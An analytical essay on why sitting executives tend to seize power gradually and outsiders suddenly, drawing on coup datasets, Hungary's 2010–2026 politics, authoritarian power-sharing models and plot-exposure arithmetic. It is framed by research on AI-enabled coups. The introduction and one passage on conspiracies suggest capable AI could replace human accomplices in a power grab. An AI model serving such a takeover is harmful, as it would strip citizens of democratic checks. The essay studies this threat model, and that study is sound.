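# Why officeholders tend to take power gradually and outsiders suddenly, and how AI affects the pattern

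## What does the argument claim?

Constitutional government can end in an afternoon or over a decade. In a coup, soldiers may surround the presidential palace, arrest the president and read a statement on the radio. A president may also stay in office and, over several years, fill the courts with allies, change the election law and scrap term limits, until no court or legislature can refuse an order. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding, a term for any weakening, by people in government, of the institutions that sustain a democracy.

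One explanation for the difference in pace is that officeholders and outsiders start from different positions. A head of government can use the powers of the office to gain more, a little at a time. A colonel has no such powers over the government, and so can only take control all at once.

The question has come up about artificial intelligence because heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies might all use very capable systems to seize power without the many human helpers they need today. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research institute Forethought, describes this danger at length. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists similar groups that might use automated armies to seize power, including foreign enemies, company insiders and politicians already in power. If people's starting positions determine how quickly they take power, these groups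 would not all move at the same pace.

### From a contrast to an argument

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview with one of the researchers behind the Forethought study, contrasts military coups with executive coups. Davidson says a military coup usually starts with a senior general, who already has the authority to move troops. Battalions seize important buildings, the plotters announce that they have won, and if nobody contests the announcement, they take power. The shift is abrupt and illegal. What Davidson calls an executive coup starts with a sitting head of state who, in a democracy, is heavily constrained. That leader puts loyalists into the judiciary and the legislature and passes laws that move power to the executive. Eventually the last check on the leader is gone, but it is hard to say exactly when that happened. Davidson's example is Venezuela,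 which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and which most observers considered an authoritarian state by 2020.

This is a description, and it leaves open why the two should differ. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The office of head of government comes with legal levers: powers such as appointment, decree or prosecution, which the holder can use to gain more power without openly breaking the law.
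2. With these levers an incumbent can move in small steps. Each step looks lawful, or at least arguable, and none settles the matter alone.
3. An actor without the levers cannot take such steps. Whatever brings a colonel or a rebel closer to running the executive is an open breach of the law, and a half-finished breach invites arrest.
4. So position shapes tempo. Incumbents tend towards an incremental strategy, a series of steps of which none is decisive. Outsiders tend towards an abrupt one, a single decisive act or a few within days.

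An incumbent here is the person who lawfully heads a country's executive when the attempt to take power begins. Everyone else is an outsider, even if they hold another high office.

The argument explains why incumbents can take power gradually, but not why they tend to. The levers of office give them a slow option without removing the fast one, since a president with a loyal army can still send tanks to parliament. The usual explanation for preferring the slow option is that small steps meet less resistance. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) observes that changes to electoral commissions or district boundaries may seem too arcane to bring crowds into the street, and that gradual backsliding often lacks an event that would trigger protests. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021), which draws on sixteen cases, likewise holds that incremental abuses divide and disorient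 the opposition.

The claim is much stronger for outsiders, who supposedly have no way to take power gradually. A president who seizes power overnight is only weak evidence against the argument, since presidents could always do that. Stronger evidence would be a colonel who took over a state through a series of small lawful steps.

### Coups, self-coups and aggrandizement

Writers use the same words for different things. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, points out that "self-coup", "autogolpe" (the Spanish equivalent), "executive coup" and "incumbent takeover" are all used to describe leaders who overstay, and that existing definitions often confuse expanding one's powers with extending one's term.

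"Coup" is the most settled of these words. The standard definition comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which compared fourteen earlier studies. A coup attempt is an illegal and overt effort by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet coup attempt therefore failed, because the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. A coup does not have to be violent, and most are bloodless.

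In a self-coup, an incumbent suddenly and unlawfully suspends or overrides the bodies that check the executive. Bermeo also calls this an executive coup, and describes an elected leader who suspends the constitution to amass power in "one swift sweep", as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Davidson uses the term more broadly, and agreed on AXRP that a self-coup is the same thing as the gradual process in Venezuela.

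Bermeo uses a separate term, executive aggrandizement, for the gradual process. An elected executive stays in office and weakens the checks on executive power one by one through legal channels. Bermeo says the defining feature is that each change either goes to some sort of vote or is legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the voters.

Incumbent takeover is the broadest term, covering any ending of constitutional limits by the incumbent, whether sudden or gradual. In *Regime Transitions Revisited*, a doctoral dissertation built on a dataset of more than 2,000 political regimes, Djuve (2021) uses it both for leaders who suspend the democratic institutions that brought them to office and for those who turn a one-party regime into a personal one. The dataset's "self-coup" category is broad too, and includes the abolition of presidential term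 limits, laws that formalize the dominance of one party, and a rigged election in a country that used to hold fair ones. Bermeo would classify much of that as aggrandizement or electoral manipulation.

These definitions already contain part of the argument's conclusion. Aggrandizement is by definition slow and carried out by incumbents, so finding that incumbents aggrandize slowly is not evidence for the argument. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidate events because the leader had acted on his own behalf, so their count of coups cannot show how often incumbents act suddenly. They also left out cases in which soldiers gained power without removing the leader. In December 1964 South Vietnamese officers dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders but made no attempt to remove President Phan Khac Suu, and in 1959 the Argentine military forced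 out President Frondizi's cabinet while Frondizi stayed. Both look like outsiders taking part of the power instead of all of it, which the argument says is hard for them to do. Anyone who compares a list of coups with a list of aggrandizers will find the expected pattern, but some of it would appear even if the argument were false.

### Why a general is an outsider

The argument counts an army commander as an outsider. This may seem odd, because a general holds public office, draws on a public budget and has some legal powers over promotions, postings and the movement of units. Powell and Thyne treat such people as insiders to the state, with good reason. If coups didn't have to be carried out by insiders, they would be hard to tell apart from revolutions or invasions. For example, the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 was not a coup, because foreigners carried it out.

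The argument is about executive powers, such as naming judges and issuing decrees. A general can make a coup easier by promoting friendly colonels, but no number of promotions gives the general those powers lawfully. To take power, the general must at some point jump from commanding the army to commanding the government, because the law provides no gradual route.

Civilians can be outsiders too. Powell and Thyne count as a coup attempt the 1962 bid for power by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, which failed because he could not win support throughout the military. The argument separates the head of the executive from everyone else, including army officers and rebels. Dia's case shows that this line is not always clear, since a country with both a president and a prime minister divides executive power between two people, but it is usually easy to tell who heads the executive.

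### Speed, legality and openness

Speed, legality and openness are separate properties, though discussions of this subject tend to associate gradual takeovers with legality and sudden ones with illegality and openness. Some cases do fit these pairings. The Moscow plotters of 1991 acted quickly, illegally and openly. Turkey's government under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan acted slowly and lawfully, and also openly, putting some two dozen constitutional changes to a referendum in 2010. Cases that combine the properties in other ways test the argument.

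An incumbent can take one very large step quickly and legally if the constitution grants broad enough emergency or decree powers. In 1962 Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria through a vote of confidence, quickly dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. According to Powell and Thyne, he did all of this within the rules of the constitution. Fujimori's self-coup was as quick, but it was unconstitutional.

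An outsider can also act legally, within limits. During mass protests in Thailand in 2008, General Anupong bluntly advised Prime Minister Somchai to step down. Powell and Thyne class this as lawful political pressure. Anupong gave the advice openly, but it was not a lever in the argument's sense, because Somchai could refuse it.

Premise 3 seems to rule out attempts that are slow, illegal and open, but insurgents can break the law openly for years. They avoid arrest because they have their own armed force and somewhere to keep it. Powell and Thyne, for example, exclude the first major offensive of El Salvador's FMLN rebels in 1981 from their data because no part of the government helped the rebels. The premise should therefore say that an outsider must move fast unless the state is too weak, or too far away, to stop a slow attempt.

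Secrecy also makes coups look more sudden than they are. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments invent them to justify repression. In October 2000, for instance, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and no one can tell whether they would have gone through with it. But coups begin as plots, and officers may spend months sounding out colleagues before anything happens that a newspaper could report. An outsider who can stay hidden can prepare step by step, as an incumbent does, and needs speed only once the plan comes into the open.

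Incumbents conceal things too, though they usually hide the purpose of an act rather than the act itself. Bermeo describes how governments tilt elections long before polling day by packing electoral commissions, hampering voter registration or keeping rivals off the ballot. These measures seldom obviously break the law. A new registration rule is public, but its purpose is hard to prove because established democracies change such rules all the time.

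Outsiders also try to look lawful. In what Bermeo calls "promissory coups", the leaders claim to be defending democracy and promise early elections. These rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. The promise may soften the reaction abroad, but it does not give the plotters a lawful first step, and the argument depends on outsiders lacking one.

### Where the argument sits among regime changes

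Djuve sorts all regime transitions, meaning substantial changes in the formal and informal rules for selecting leaders, by who drives them (elites or opposition forces) and by whether they modify the existing leadership (reform) or oust it (rupture). Every transition led by an incumbent goes in one cell, elite-driven reform. The other examples in the table follow from these definitions.

| | Reform | Rupture |
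|---|---|---|
| **Elites** | Change led by the incumbent, such as Alexander Lukashenko's 1996 constitutional amendments in Belarus | A coup from within the state, such as Hafez al-Assad's in Syria in 1970 |
| **Opposition** | Change that opposition forces push through without ousting the leadership | A popular uprising that topples the government, such as Tunisia's in 2011 |

Djuve's second dimension records whether the leadership survives a change, not how long the change takes, so a "reform" can be sudden. Fujimori's self-coup in Peru happened in one sweep, but it is an incumbent-led transition in Djuve's data, and hence a reform, because Fujimori remained president. The argument is therefore not simply the table's diagonal, as it would be if "reform" meant gradual and "rupture" meant sudden.

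The argument in effect adds tempo as a third dimension, with a guess about each cell. Takeovers in the elite-reform cell should mostly be slow, with self-coups as a fast minority. Coups should be fast, and popular uprisings fairly fast, because crowds cannot keep protesting for years, although civil wars are an exception. The cell for opposition-driven reform should contain hardly any takeovers, because premise 3 rules out an outsider gaining power bit by bit while the old leadership stays in place.

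Djuve finds that executive constraints (the practical ability of courts and legislatures to limit what the executive does) help to predict incumbent takeovers but not coups, which gives some support for treating incumbents as a separate class. The speed of a takeover is harder to measure from such data. Every transition in the dataset needs a date, and Djuve acknowledges that incumbent-led transitions can be gradual, which makes any threshold somewhat arbitrary. If a president spends eight years weakening the courts and then removes the term limit, the dataset may record only the day the limit was removed, making the takeover look as sudden as a coup.

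## How does a sitting executive turn legal powers into more power?

Few legal powers work alone. A president who wants to prosecute a rival needs a cooperative prosecutor, and appointing one may require a majority in parliament. The importance of each power therefore depends on what it requires and what it lets the executive do next.

*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015) focuses on how incumbents make themselves hard to remove by using ordinary rules that healthy democracies also have, such as libel law and voter registration. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) focuses more on leaders who win an election and then use the mandate to rewrite the rules, often including the constitution. Its main example is Hungary under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026.

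### The levers, one by one

Appointments are usually the easiest power to use, since they require only a vacancy and, in many countries, a vote that the governing party can win. A government without vacancies can create them. Orbán's government in Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges, and because the most senior judges ran the courts, this opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. In 2017 Poland's government proposed letting the justice minister fire court presidents during the six months after the law passed. Protests led the president to veto two of three judicial bills. Loyal appointees let the executive use other powers, because officials decide whom to prosecute, which broadcaster to fine and how to run elections. Orbán also lengthened the terms of many new officials so that they would stay in office if he lost an election.

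Changing a court's size or jurisdiction takes a law, or a constitutional amendment if the constitution fixes the number of judges. Erdoğan's government in Turkey added judges to the Constitutional Court while giving it many more cases to hear, and Orbán did the same a year later. According to Scheppele, this confused critics, who could not tell whether the government was packing the court or helping it, since a busier court does need more judges. The incumbent benefits later, when someone challenges a new election law or decree and the case goes to friendly judges. Varol observes that incumbents can use judicial review, normally a check on them, to consolidate power and avoid accountability.

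Spending decisions attract even less attention, and they can leave a government with fewer critics by the next election without any censorship. Once parliament has voted the money, a ministry can stop advertising in a critical newspaper, which then loses income until a businessman close to the government buys it. The ministry can also cut off a civil society group's funding without closing the group. Scheppele argues that the victims have little recourse because most courts do not recognise a right to a job, to housing or to run a business free of inspections.

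Media regulation needs a statute and a regulator with loyal members, so it tends to depend on earlier appointments, but an executive can sue for libel without either. Varol describes incumbents who sue journalists instead of jailing them, which makes criticism expensive while leaving the press formally free. A weaker press makes later steps easier, since many are technical and the public will not hear about them unless a reporter explains them.

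Changing electoral rules requires a legislative majority. The changes Varol lists concern voter registration, barriers to new parties and campaign finance, and governments usually justify them as ways to prevent fraud or promote stability. These are probably the most valuable changes a simple majority can make, because rules that favor the majority help it win the next election.

An executive can prosecute opponents selectively without passing a new law, as long as there is an existing offence to charge and a prosecutor willing to charge it. Varol's examples are charges for non-political crimes, sometimes brought with the help of surveillance powers that a government acquired to fight terrorism or organised crime. Scheppele notes that the defendants rarely stay in jail for long. The case can still help the executive if it keeps them busy or discredits them until voting is over.

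Emergency powers fit the gradual pattern worst, because they need a declaration, and often parliament's consent, and everyone notices. Scheppele finds that the new autocrats do not turn to them first. Still, an emergency can persuade the institutions that check the executive to go along with it. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review of mathematical models, describes a model by Howell and colleagues in which a court or legislature disagrees with the executive in normal times but agrees in a crisis. Because it doesn't know which is coming, it may accept some extra executive authority in advance, and the executive can then expand that authority further.

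Constitutional amendment is the hardest legal tool for an executive to use and the most powerful, because it can legalize whatever was unlawful before. Amending most constitutions requires a supermajority, a referendum or both. A leader who lacks the votes in parliament can sometimes bypass it. For example, Rafael Correa, elected president of Ecuador in 2006, convened a special assembly to write a new constitution, which 64 percent of voters approved in 2008.

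Leaders take these steps in different orders, starting with whichever are available and using those to make the others possible. Correa and Orbán changed the constitution almost immediately, whereas Erdoğan and Vladimir Putin were in office for years before it was clear that they planned structural changes.

### Why small steps work

Opponents of a government rarely agree on when it has gone too far, and an incumbent can exploit this by stopping short of the point where they would agree. In a model by Chiopris and colleagues, which Grillo and colleagues also review, some incumbents are ideologues, who want an extreme policy but do not want to undermine democracy. Others are closet autocrats, who want the same policy and also want power for its own sake. Voters cannot tell the two apart. They accept institutional reforms up to some threshold and vote out an incumbent who exceeds it, and the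 threshold is lower when they think closet autocrats are common. In one equilibrium, both kinds of leader propose the largest reform voters will accept, so voters learn nothing from the proposal about which kind they have.

A government can also justify a legal change by pointing to another democracy with the same rule. Democracies vary so much in how they appoint judges, draw districts and regulate broadcasters that it can nearly always find a respectable example. Poland's government claimed that all its judicial reforms came from the laws of some other EU member state, which it did not name. Rules that are harmless in their original countries may do a lot of harm when combined, but critics have to object to the combination while parliament is considering only one piece of it.

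Scheppele adds that the new autocrats keep institutions but change who runs them, and leave a few small opposition papers and parties in place as evidence of tolerance. She argues that people watch for the wrong signs because they learned from Hitler and Stalin to look for tanks, mass arrests and the destruction of institutions.

Each step also makes the next one less risky for the government, which distinguishes the process from a run of unrelated abuses. A government that has already replaced the judges is less likely to lose in court when it redraws the districts, and once it has redrawn them, it is less likely to lose office for prosecuting an opponent. Opponents who wait for a clearer violation have fewer means of resisting it when it comes.

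Varol argues that incumbents turned to legal methods because open repression carried greater consequences after the Cold War. By 1998 the United States ran democracy-promotion programmes in more than 100 countries, and international agreements had begun to include penalties for regimes that took power unlawfully. If Varol is right, incumbents' preference for gradual, legal methods depends partly on foreign pressure and could weaken if other governments stopped applying it.

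### A model in which nobody is fooled

The explanation so far has relied on voters not noticing what is happening or not being sure about it. Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, find that small steps can lead to a catastrophe that the people harmed by it fail to stop in time, even when voters see each step clearly.

Their assumptions, as Grillo and colleagues restate them, are these:

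- Policy is a line. Voters stand at 0 and the incumbent stands somewhere between 0 and 1.
- A new challenger appears each term. With some fixed probability the challenger is a moderate at 0, exactly where the voters are. Otherwise the challenger is an extremist at −1, further from the voters than the incumbent is.
- Each term the incumbent decides whether to subvert democracy. Doing so raises the chance of staying in office when voters want a change. The chance starts at zero and never falls.
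- Voters attach no value to democracy in itself. They value it because it lets them pick somebody better later on.

Voters face a difficult choice when the incumbent subverts democracy and the challenger is an extremist. Voting the incumbent out protects future elections but gives them a worse government now.

The choice can look lopsided, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the incumbent's position is 0.5 and the voters' loss each term is the square of the distance from 0. Their loss is 0.25 under the incumbent and would be 1 under the extremist, so keeping the incumbent reduces it by 0.75 immediately. In exchange, the incumbent has a 30 percent chance, from now on, of holding on when voters want to switch. If half of future challengers are moderates, this adds about 0.04 to the voters' loss per term, and the concession would take twenty terms to look like a mistake. Then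 the incumbent subverts again, and by the time removal is practically impossible, the added loss is 0.125 a term, more than three times as high, though no single concession accounts for it.

In the actual model, unlike in this arithmetic, voters foresee the later steps. Their response depends on how appealing the politicians are. If the incumbent is very appealing, or good challengers are very rare, voters knowingly tolerate subversion because they don't expect to want a replacement. If the incumbent is very unappealing, voters will withdraw their support whatever happens, so the incumbent can stay in office only through subversion. In a 2021 working-paper version, Luo and Przeworski called the first route "populism" and the second "polarization". Democracy is safe from backsliding only between these extremes, where voters are willing to punish subversion and an incumbent who doesn't subvert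 democracy still has a fair chance of re-election. Even there, voters have to let the more appealing incumbents gain some security in office.

The result suggests that exposing a power grab is not enough to stop it, because on the populist route the voters already know. But the model treats the electorate as one person, so it cannot include the divided and disoriented opposition that Haggard describes. It also has no courts or parties that might resist on their own account. Finally, it assumes that the incumbent's advantage can only grow and that no one else can inherit it, which can be checked against what happened in Hungary.

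### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election after a severe financial crisis and years of anger at the previous government. With its Christian Democrat partner, it took 68 percent of the seats on 53 percent of the vote. The power to amend the constitution is the hardest on the list to obtain, but in Hungary's single-chamber parliament it required only one two-thirds vote, so the two parties had it from the first day.

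The new government used its legal powers at once. Scheppele counts thousands of pages of new laws in the 2010–2014 term, with early ones aimed at the judiciary, the media, the prosecutor's office, the tax authority and the election commission. The majority changed parliamentary procedure so that opposition members could not speak on the floor or offer amendments. In 2011 it adopted a new constitution with only its own side's votes, and a few months later it removed András Baka from the country's highest court. The government also enlarged the Constitutional Court and gave it jurisdiction over individual complaints, but still took three years to capture it.

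Next, ahead of the 2014 vote, the government changed the election law, redrawing the districts and altering the formula for awarding seats. Scheppele found that nearly half a million people lost their vote and another half million joined the rolls. International observers concluded that the governing party had "an undue advantage", partly because of biased media coverage and restrictive campaign rules. Fidesz won another supermajority that year and was still winning them in 2022.

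It then lost the election of 12 April 2026, in which Tisza, a new party under Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that the result closely mirrors the previous one.

| Election | Winner | Share of vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 70% |

The winning party's seat bonus was about as large in 2010, before Orbán changed the rules, as it was in 2022. So the bonus alone does not show how much the government had tilted elections in its favor, and much of that tilt must lie in things these figures leave out, such as who could vote and what they saw on television. The bonus also went to whichever party came first. Fidesz had kept a system that turned a modest majority of votes into the power to rewrite the constitution, and in 2026 another party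 won that power. Luo and Przeworski's assumption fails here because, although some of an incumbent's accumulated advantage is personal, like a loyal prosecutor, some of it passes to the next officeholder.

Magyar's government took office on 12 May and moved quickly. In June parliament amended the constitution to limit prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit applies retroactively, which in effect bars Orbán from returning, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from the Polish research institute OSW. On 13 July parliament passed another amendment, aimed at removing President Tamás Sulyok, as ABC News reported in *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). That month it also set age limits for constitutional judges and capped time served in parliament, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*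 (2026). By August Hungary had a new president, and the government had closed Orbán's Sovereignty Protection Office and temporarily shut down the state news media.

Power that an executive gains gradually through legal reforms can be undone. In 2018 Scheppele estimated that the pretence of democracy disappears a bit more than a decade after such reforms begin. That seemed to fit Russia, but in Hungary the opposition won an election in the government's sixteenth year.

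But the reversal needed the same two-thirds majority as the original changes, and Tisza won that majority with 54 percent of the vote. In Poland, a hostile president and the lack of a supermajority kept Donald Tusk's government from reversing its predecessor's changes, according to Social Europe's *Hungary’s long road from electoral autocracy to plural democracy*. If Hungary's electoral system had been more proportional, Magyar would probably have ended up in Tusk's position, with a majority too small to undo most of what his predecessor had done.

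Some gains also outlast the laws that produced them, because a parliament can repeal a statute more easily than it can recreate an independent newspaper or a generation of neutral officials. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, warns of entrenched veto players, compromised institutions and empty coffers. In August the 2011 constitution was still in force and many of Orbán's appointees were still in place. For that reason, The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* described the transition as still in jeopardy.

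A further worry is that removing loyalists by constitutional amendment looks a lot like installing them that way. Orbán himself used age limits for judges. McCarthy (2026) argues in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, that Magyar has no mandate to weaken constitutional and judicial barriers. Scheppele, who wanted Orbán's system gone, said in an ECPS interview, *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary*, that Magyar could simply take over the machinery and become the next dictator. The term limit is at least some evidence against this, because it will bind Magyar too. But RevDem's *Constitutional Enthusiasm in Hungary* (2026) cites research finding that successful returns to democracy after an authoritarian period are rare, and that the democrats who take over often turn authoritarian themselves.

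Officeholders in Hungary have also moved faster than "gradual" suggests. Orbán made most of his legal changes within one four-year term, and Magyar's government passed two constitutional amendments in about two months. Both had a supermajority. Incumbents with fewer votes have to take longer, which suggests that the pace depends on the remaining obstacles as well as on holding office.

### Rulers who answer to allies, not voters

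Autocrats don't face real elections, but their allies can overthrow them. If small steps work because they keep opponents from uniting, the same approach should also work in a politburo or a junta.

The standard account is Milan Svolik's 2012 model of power-sharing, which is the starting point for Cheung's 2024 Duke University doctoral dissertation, *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*. A dictator governs with a group of allies and would like a larger share of power. The allies' only real sanction is rebellion, which succeeds only if enough of them join. Those who join a failed rebellion can expect exile or death. Since the allies cannot fully observe what the dictator is doing, each has to guess how serious the threat is and whether the others will act. Sometimes they hold back when they should have rebelled, and the dictator becomes stronger. Svolik calls a regime "contested" while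 the allies can still threaten the ruler and "established" once they cannot. In the model, a contested regime has a small chance of becoming established, and the change is irreversible.

A large group of powerful allies can be less likely to restrain a ruler than a small one. If only one general is able to stop the ruler, that general knows that nobody else will. If ten people are able to, each can hope that another will take the risk, because everyone in the circle benefits from a restrained ruler but only those who resist may be shot for it. A ruler can therefore meet no resistance even when surrounded by people strong enough to intervene. It is difficult to tell how often this happens, because allies who are waiting for someone else to act look just like allies who are content, or who fear that a rival faction would side with the ruler.

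Cheung objects that the dictator in Svolik's model can choose only whether to grab power, because the size of the grab is fixed. Svolik acknowledged that a real dictator would choose the size too, and Cheung builds the theory around that choice. In this theory, a ruler whose allies are strong starts with moves that seem to threaten only a few individuals. These moves weaken the allies' ability to coordinate, which makes bolder moves safer later.

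Anwar Sadat is Cheung's main case. Egypt's ruling elite accepted Sadat as president in 1970 because he seemed easy to control, and some American diplomats expected him to last only a few weeks. Over six years he weakened and eventually dismantled the institutions meant to restrain him, mostly by going after the people in them. Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia took over the home ministry in 1986, which gave him control of the police. That control helped him oust his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, twelve years later. Le Kha Phieu, the leader of Vietnam's Communist Party, moved too quickly. He tried to change the party's statutes so that he could also be president, but the old guard united against him and he lost his post in 2001.

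To test the idea more widely, Cheung assembled yearly data on 386 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2004 and sorted their tactics into three groups, from least to most provocative:

- personnel management, meaning cabinet reshuffles and purges
- institutional restructuring, meaning the creation of a new party or of armed forces to balance the regular army
- appropriation, meaning that the leader holds several top posts at once or puts family members in power

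A leader may use any combination in a given year, which makes eight possible states. Cheung then uses a Markov model to estimate the chance of moving from each state to each other state the following year, assuming that this chance depends only on the current state.

The estimates mostly fit the theory. Leaders who used none of the tactics had a 68 percent chance of still using none a year later, and those who did start were most likely to begin with personnel. Moves between neighbouring states in the model were far more common than leaps from mild tactics to provocative ones. Leaders who used all three tactics had a 93 percent chance of still using all three the next year, which is close to Svolik's claim that there is no way back. If the model is run forward indefinitely, about 80 percent of leaders are using all three.

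There is reason for some caution about these numbers. Cheung codes a new paramilitary force as present in every year that it survives, so institutional restructuring will appear to persist whatever the leader intended. The eight states do not include losing office, so leaders who overreached and fell drop out of the data, and the 80 percent figure describes rulers who are never overthrown. The main model also omits outside factors such as wars and economic crises. Yearly data cannot show the order of events within a year, and because the model accounts for only the previous year, it cannot capture a six-year campaign like Sadat's. The dissertation also reports its sample size inconsistently, elsewhere giving it as 363 leaders.

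The first-year figures are a bigger problem for the idea that leaders start with safer tactics and work up to riskier ones. Of the 328 leaders for whom Cheung reports a first year in office, 161 were already in a state that included appropriation, supposedly the riskiest tactic. Many probably held several posts from the start, like an officer who becomes president and keeps command of the army. Others did not need to be careful. When Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, he faced a much weaker party elite than Sadat had, and he purged and killed sixty senior party members that year.

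## Why would an actor without office have to move suddenly?

A colonel who wants to run the country can't appoint judges or sign decrees, so he can't take the slow route that Orbán and Sadat took. That alone doesn't mean he has to hurry, since in principle he could prepare quietly for ten years and then act.

Four pressures are supposed to force an outsider to move suddenly. Preparing a coup is a crime that others may discover. The government can remove a rival it has noticed. A good opportunity may pass. And supporters will come forward only if they expect others to do so at the same moment. These explanations are not equally convincing, and some account better for when an outsider acts than for how fast.

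### The longer a plot runs, the more chances it has to leak

A president's staff are doing their jobs when they draft a bill to weaken the courts, but officers who plan a coup are committing a serious crime before they act. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature* reports that in September 2024 the authorities in Benin detained a former sports minister and a prominent businessman for allegedly plotting against President Patrice Talon, though no coup had taken place. Those who try and fail may be executed. After a failed attempt in Ghana in 1967, a firing squad shot two lieutenants in public, according to Reuters. A conspirator with doubts therefore has a strong reason to inform on the others before somebody else does.

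Nobody knows how often plots leak. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global register kept at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. These figures don't show what share of plots get caught, because a plot that its members quietly abandoned may leave no trace. In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) checked the standard datasets against memoirs, archives and regional scholarship on Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The datasets covered successful and failed coups fairly well, but plots and rumours often appeared only in the regional works. Counts can also be too high. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2015) counts both thwarted and alleged plots from what government officials report, and officials sometimes invent them.

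There is no reliable rate of exposure, so the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose each conspirator has a 1 percent chance per month of exposing the plot, through carelessness or betrayal, and that these chances are independent. The probability that the plot stays secret is then 0.99^(people × months).

| Conspirators | Months | Chance that the plot is still secret |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.82 |
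| 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.62 |

An incumbent who takes ten steps in public, each with a 3 percent chance of provoking removal, would survive all ten with probability 0.97^10, or 0.74. Zhu recounts one such removal in Niger, where President Mamadou Tandja tried in 2009 to amend the constitution to allow a third term and the army overthrew him the next year. This risk arises only once per step for the incumbent, who can therefore wait two years between steps without adding to the danger. Conspirators run a risk every month, so twenty of them who want the same 0.74 chance have to finish in about six weeks.

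These results depend heavily on the assumed rates. Conspirators who were ten times as discreet would have an 89 percent chance of keeping their secret for six months, and an incumbent who ran a 10 percent risk at each step would survive all ten only about a third of the time. The example therefore shows only that delay increases the risk for plotters and may not increase it for incumbents, not that incumbents are safer than plotters.

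The formula treats each conspirator's risk of exposure as independent, but conspirators share friends, phones and meeting places, so one informer may betray them all. If each person's own risk stays at 1 percent a month, these links make a plot safer than the formula implies, because leaks are concentrated in fewer plots and more plots have none. In the extreme case, where only a single shared weakness, such as a tapped phone, can expose any of the twenty, the plot survives six months with probability 0.94 instead of 0.30.

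The risk of exposure probably also varies over time. It is probably highest when the group approaches a new recruit, who may go straight to the police. A group that has finished recruiting might be able to wait for quite a while, although the last people it approached are likely to be the ones it trusted least. An incumbent's earlier steps also change the risk of later ones. Capturing a court makes the next step safer, but resentment can build until people will not tolerate another step.

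People and months enter the formula in the same way, so a plotter who needs half as many accomplices can take twice as long at the same risk. For example, two people preparing for two years are safer than twenty preparing for six months. If AI can stand in for human helpers, some outsiders could prepare more slowly than past conspirators could, at least while nobody in the government suspected them.

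### A rival in plain sight can lose the job first

An ambitious general could avoid the problem of secrecy by building a following openly, which is legal and which popular generals do anyway. But the head of government, whose job the general wants, can see this happening and can usually dismiss the general.

Rulers use this power often. *Purging Militaries* introduces a dataset of 1,007 purges in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005. It finds that a country's average chance of a purge in a given year was 18% in Latin America and between 24% and 26% in other regions. These figures don't measure the risk to a particular officer, since a purge in the data may remove just one person, and they include dismissals for incompetence. Still, at a rate of 25% a year, a country would have only about a one in three chance of going four years without a purge.

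A careful ruler can also remove one rival without alarming the others. Saudi Arabia arrested Mohammed bin Nayef, a former crown prince, in March 2020 and charged him with treason. Political Violence at Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* observes that the arrest cleared the way for Mohammed bin Salman to succeed his father and did not provoke other members of the royal family to retaliate.

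Dismissing a rival can also set off the coup it was meant to prevent. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was out of the country. Officers loyal to Musharraf refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. Idi Amin likewise overthrew Uganda's president, Milton Obote, in 1971 after Obote tried to weaken him.

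Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, uses cases like these to ask when a ruler can purge officers safely. Sudduth's model has two periods. In the first, the ruler chooses the severity of the purge, *c*, where zero means no purge. The officers see this choice and either rebel at once or wait. If they rebel at once, they succeed with probability *p₁*. If they wait, the purge takes effect and their later chance of success is *p₂*/(1 + *c*), where *p₂* is what that chance would have been without a purge. They rebel at once if *p₁* is greater than *p₂*/(1 + *c*).

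Suppose the officers would have a 50 percent chance of success both now and later. Any purge would lower their later chance, so they strike now. But suppose they are temporarily weak, with a 20 percent chance now that would recover to 50 percent later. The ruler can then set *c* as high as 1.5, which cuts their later chance to 20 percent, and they will tolerate it. The model therefore predicts that rulers purge when the danger of a coup is low. Sudduth tests this on 438 authoritarian leaders between 1969 and 2003. Leaders who had come to power in a coup faced an unusually low risk of another one in their first few years, and they were most likely to purge the army in those years.

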